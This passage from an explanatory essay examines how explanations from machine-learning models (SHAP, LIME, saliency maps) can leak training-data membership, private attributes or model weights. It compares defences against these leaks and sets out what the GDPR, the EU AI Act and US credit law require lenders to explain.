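| CIFAR-10 | 62–66% | 53–56% | 84% → 77% |
| CINIC-10 | 71–74% | 53–56% | 63% → 62% |
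| Traffic signs | 78–84% | 52–54% | 75% → 74% |
| Forged faces | 68–70% | 53–55% | 70% → 67% |

With the defence, the attack found at most 0.15 per cent of members on traffic signs at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, down from between 12 and 37 per cent. However, Sharma and colleagues set aside only 600 traffic-sign records to test the attack. If about half were non-members, even one false positive would push the rate above 0.1 per cent. On the other datasets, the attack had found at most 1.5 per cent of members before the defence, so there was little to reduce.

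The penalties apply only to training images, so the loss doesn't directly make members and non-members behave alike. In the ordinary CIFAR-100 model, masking 10 per cent of the pixels changed predictions more for members (an average divergence of 2.6) than for non-members (2.2). The defence reversed the order, with 0.12 for members and 0.18 for non-members. An attacker who still looked for larger changes among members would get the wrong answer, but one who knew about the reversal could use it.

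Sharma and colleagues partly tested this by training an attack classifier on the defended model's own members and non-members, so it could learn the reversed pattern. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was 58 per cent accurate and had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.90 when the penalties were switched off. On traffic signs, the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. This is better evidence than a test with a fixed attacker, although the classifier used the same kinds of measurement as before. They left attackers who change their method to future work and did not test the likelihood-ratio attack, feature inference or extraction.

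The defence also made the explanations less faithful to the model. One measure of faithfulness compares the total score of a group of pixels with the change in the output when those pixels are removed. This measure was already low, between 0 and 0.11, and the defence brought it close to zero or below. Sharma and colleagues argue that the maps remain useful because they resemble the original ones, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for most methods. But a map can look sensible and still reveal little about what the model does, and when scores are all positive, cosine similarity can be high even if the rankings differ. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) rank their features in opposite orders but have a similarity of 0.71.

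### Spreading the scores across features

*Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* starts from the idea that a few dominant scores may identify a training record. It penalises forecasting models for such explanations. The scores first become shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and their entropy $H$ measures how evenly the importance is spread:

$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad L=L_{\text{error}}+\lambda(\alpha-H)^2$$

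Here $L_{\text{error}}$ is the squared forecasting error, $\alpha$ is the target entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The applicant's scores of −5 and −4 have an entropy of 0.687, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two features. Scores of −9 and 0 have an entropy of zero, so training would push the model away from them.

The researchers tested this on forecasts of electricity use in three British houses. The average error rose by about 11 per cent in two houses and fell by 15 per cent in the third. Entropy increased in all three, but only slightly in two of them. The rankings of features for new records became less similar to those for training records. On one of the five measures, the third house did slightly worse with the defence than without it.

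None of this shows how many members an attacker could identify. The five "attacks" measure entropy and similarity and don't count correct and incorrect guesses. Training was meant to increase one of these measures. Each model also learned from a single house, and the experiment compared earlier and later hours in that house, so it can't show whether an attacker could tell which households were in the training data.

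Spreading the scores more evenly wouldn't protect the applicant either. Hers are already almost perfectly even, and the thief can still compute her income from the −5.

Changing the training data was no more reliable. Allana and colleagues replaced the real records with artificial ones with similar statistics, then repeated the attribute inference attack. The attack became less successful in 48 per cent of tests and more successful in the rest, by up to 27 percentage points for LIME. The victims' own records still went into the explainer, so the scores still reflected their race and sex.

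### Protecting only the predictions

MemGuard alters a model's confidence scores to mislead a membership classifier, but leaves the explanations unchanged. For example, a service might report 93 per cent confidence for a training record when the model's actual confidence is 99 per cent.

Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues' attack, using LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the same attack was 79 to 86 per cent accurate on CIFAR-100 with MemGuard, almost the same as without it.

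Oksuz and colleagues attribute the attack's success against MemGuard to the unprotected explanations, but its repeated queries may matter more. On CIFAR-100 without MemGuard, a version of the attack that used no explanations reached an AUC of 0.935 by altering images and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. MemGuard's small changes to each confidence score may not hide a large fall. Testing that version against MemGuard would show how much the explanations contribute.

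An operator who alters predictions to reduce leakage must also alter the SHAP explanations to match. Otherwise, a user can recover the true prediction by adding SHAP's base value and scores.

### Limiting queries and protecting stored reports

Query limits affect attackers who get explanations from the service itself. Oksuz and colleagues report that limits slowed *AUTOLYCUS*, and the lender can also watch for suspicious patterns of requests. But a rival can spread the requests across many accounts. If each customer is limited to 20 explanations, a rival who invents five customers can make the 100 queries that Luo and colleagues used to infer private features. Attacking a linear model with exact Shapley values takes only two queries, which no practical limit would prevent. Limits therefore work best when the lender verifies each customer's identity and the attack needs thousands of queries.

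The lender can also leave details out of the letter. Removing the applicant's feature values reduces leakage more than withholding LIME's bin edges, because an attacker with similar records can use those to estimate substitute edges.

Protecting reports from theft requires a different approach. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating reports as sensitive data by encrypting them, limiting access to staff who need it, logging who opens each report, and setting a date for deleting it. These are ordinary security practices, and no study has measured how well they protect explanations. They also cover only the lender's copy, so they don't help if the applicant posts her letter online.

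The table matches measures to the five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation.

| How the attacker gets the explanation | Measures that can help | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | Altered scores, query limits, identity checks | Averaging, multiple accounts, attacks that need few queries |
| The attacker derives it from predictions | Less precise predictions, query limits, changes to training | Slower attacks with more queries |
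| Someone else's report leaks | Noise, omitted feature values, access controls, deletion | Theft before deletion, copies the customer shares |
| An insider has it | Restricted access to training and debugging data | Misuse by people who need access |
| The operator publishes a global explanation | Privacy tests before publication | Anything the tests missed, since copies can't be recalled |

### Why switching explanations off is not enough

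The simplest restriction is to return no explanations, but an attacker who can query the model may still produce them. The toy lender has only three unknown numbers, so a rival can calculate them from the points given to three suitable applications. For a more complicated model, the attacker can run LIME on the service's predictions or imitate its saliency maps, as Zhao and colleagues did.

An attacker needs more queries without explanations, so switching them off is most useful where the service limits queries tightly and returns only a label. If the service returns exact scores to anyone who asks, switching explanations off mostly delays the attacker while taking them away from honest customers.

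The thief is the exception because he can't run an explainer on the applicant's record, which is what he is trying to find. Without the lender's letter, he would not have had the −5 he needed to compute her income, but she would not have learned why the lender turned her down.

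## How much explanation does the law require?

In both the European Union and the United States, a lender that uses software to reject applicants and never tells them why is probably breaking the law. But neither jurisdiction clearly requires the lender to disclose exact feature importance scores, so it can usually give less detail than most attacks on those scores need.

### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

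The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing an online credit application. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a long dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in the law's preamble.

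In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that EU law requires an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

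An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

A reply like that would give a rival the toy lender's entire model, because the formula is the model. A thief could use the formula to work out the applicant's income, if the letter didn't already state it.

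The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. For a credit profile, it suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

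A company therefore doesn't automatically have to disclose its algorithm, but it can't always keep it secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

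A lender could use the research on model extraction to argue against releasing exact scores. It could also point out that SHAP scores may expose past borrowers whose records are in a small background dataset. But under this ruling, the lender doesn't make the final decision on either argument.

The applicant also has a right to a copy of her data. A lender can leave her income out of the refusal letter, but it must supply the figure if she asks for her data. Sending the letter and the data separately helps only if a thief doesn't get both.

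The Court relied partly on guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, companies should find simple ways to describe the reasons or criteria behind a decision, but are not necessarily expected to disclose the full algorithm. The passages quoted in the judgment concern clarity rather than privacy attacks, so they support short explanations without showing that they are safe.

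### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, requires the organisation using the system to provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

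Article 86 isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It doesn't mention feature scores or require a specific number of reasons.

The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate starting date. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify credit-scoring systems this way, along with the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. It is therefore uncertain whether a credit applicant can use Article 86 before then.

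The same amendment largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender might therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't cover its existing model even after December 2027. The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough, according to the text quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a bankers' forum.

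The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give every principal reason, and the reasons must accurately describe factors it used. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

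The Bureau accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, including picking the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. If the toy lender's average applicant earns 40 thousand and has missed one payment, the woman it refused falls short by 5 points for income and 4 for missed payments. These shortfalls are the sizes of her Shapley values. A lender with a model like this could use Shapley values to choose the reasons without disclosing the values.

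Another accepted method compares her with applicants who barely passed. Suppose they earn 34 thousand on average and have missed one payment, which gives them exactly the 35 points they need. She now falls short by 2 points on income and 4 on missed payments, so the order of the reasons reverses.

A separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used in refusing an applicant. They must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Each letter with a score gives an exact prediction to a rival trying to copy the scoring model.

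In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew some of its guidance on these duties, including a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, and the National Consumer Law Center argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

### Four reasons beside eight scores

Suppose another lender's model uses eight features to predict the probability that an applicant will repay. Its base value is 0.7400, and it gives one applicant 0.4748, which is too low for a loan. The table compares a plain refusal letter with the full SHAP output.

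| Feature | Refusal letter | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | First reason | −0.1184 |
| Missed payments | Second reason | −0.0962 |
| Length of residence | Third reason | −0.0417 |
| Recent credit applications | Fourth reason | −0.0305 |
| Age of oldest account | Not mentioned | −0.0088 |
| Part-time work | Not mentioned | −0.0041 |
| Savings | Not mentioned | +0.0126 |
| Time in current job | Not mentioned | +0.0219 |

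Explanation services such as Amazon's return something like the right-hand column. None of the three laws expressly requires this, and an unexplained list of decimals might not meet the EU requirement for a clear explanation.

The letter contains far less information than the SHAP scores. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to choose and order four reasons out of eight, so the letter can convey at most 10.7 bits. If each SHAP score can take about 4,000 values, from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.0001, a single score, such as the one for income, can convey up to 12 bits, which is more than the whole letter, and all eight can convey up to 96.

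| Attack | What it needs from the explanation | What four reasons provide |
|---|---|---|
| Computing income from a Shapley value | The exact score for income | A hint that her income is low |
| Testing membership by the variance of the scores | The size of every score | Almost nothing about size |
| Testing membership by LIME distance | The coefficients and intercept | Neither |
| Recovering a model's weights from gradients or exact SHAP scores | Precise numbers | Only an order of importance |
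| Inferring sex or race | Scores for that attribute or related features | A clue, if a reason is closely related to it |
| Choosing queries as in *AUTOLYCUS* | The most important features | Most of what the attacker needs |

### What a plain letter could still leak

None of these attacks was tested on letters that give four reasons, so we can't call such letters safe. Someone who steals one can learn that the applicant has missed payments, which may be the fact she most wanted to hide. A rival can also collect hundreds of letters by filing fake applications.

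Suppose the toy lender compares applicants with the average and lists the larger shortfall as the first reason. The rival makes up applicants with two missed payments and finds that the first reason switches from income to missed payments at an income of 36 thousand. With three missed payments, the switch comes at 32 thousand. The rival has learned, without seeing a score, that one missed payment counts as much as 4 thousand of income.

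But the rival can learn the same trade-off from yes-or-no answers, without the reasons. The lowest income that gets a loan is 38 thousand with two missed payments and 42 thousand with three, again a difference of 4 thousand.

The features named in a letter might add more to what an attacker can learn if the model is complicated. On average, feature rankings did not help Magara and colleagues choose queries, but they did help Ma and colleagues train copies of some molecule classifiers. The molecule rankings covered every atom, so that result may not apply to a letter that names four features.

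The kind of explanation suggested by the Court of Justice carries a different risk. If the toy lender writes that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 42 thousand, a thief who knows the formula can solve

$$20 + 0.5 \times 42 - 2x_2 = 35$$

and learn that she missed three payments. If the letter also says that she needed 12 thousand more, he learns that she earns 30 thousand. That distance is also what some membership attacks use. An explanation can be short, useful and lawful and still give away private data.

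Defences that alter the scores can also create a legal problem. In the eight-feature example, the fourth and fifth scores are only 0.0217 apart. If the lender added independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each score before choosing its reasons, those two would swap places about 30 per cent of the time. The letter could then name the age of the applicant's oldest account and omit a more important reason. The lender can avoid this by choosing the reasons from the exact scores and adding noise only to the numbers it releases.

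### When secrecy becomes an excuse

Consumer groups worry that companies will use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need explanations to notice mistakes and discrimination and to decide whether to complain. It wants companies to disclose the AI system's purpose, the specific data it used and how it reached the result. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

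Those who favour limits can point to the GDPR, which says that access to personal data should not harm other people's rights or trade secrets. Research on privacy attacks strengthens their case against giving exact scores to anyone who can query a model. It gives much less support for withholding the main reasons for a decision from a rejected applicant, and most of what BEUC asks for doesn't require exact scores.

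The harder disagreement is about whether people can check the explanations they receive. In CK's case, what the company told her didn't match the result that lost her the contract, which shows why people distrust short explanations. An applicant who receives four reasons can't tell whether they are the real ones.

Exact scores would help her less than they seem to, because she couldn't detect false ones by adding them up. The toy lender's true scores of −5 and −4 add up to −9, but so do false scores of −9 and 0, and both sets fit her 29 points.

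A data protection authority is better placed to check, because the GDPR gives it the power to obtain the information it needs from the lender, and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. It could rerun the model and compare the results with the letter. This works only if the lender keeps enough records to reproduce the decision, and those records need the same access controls as any other stored explanation.
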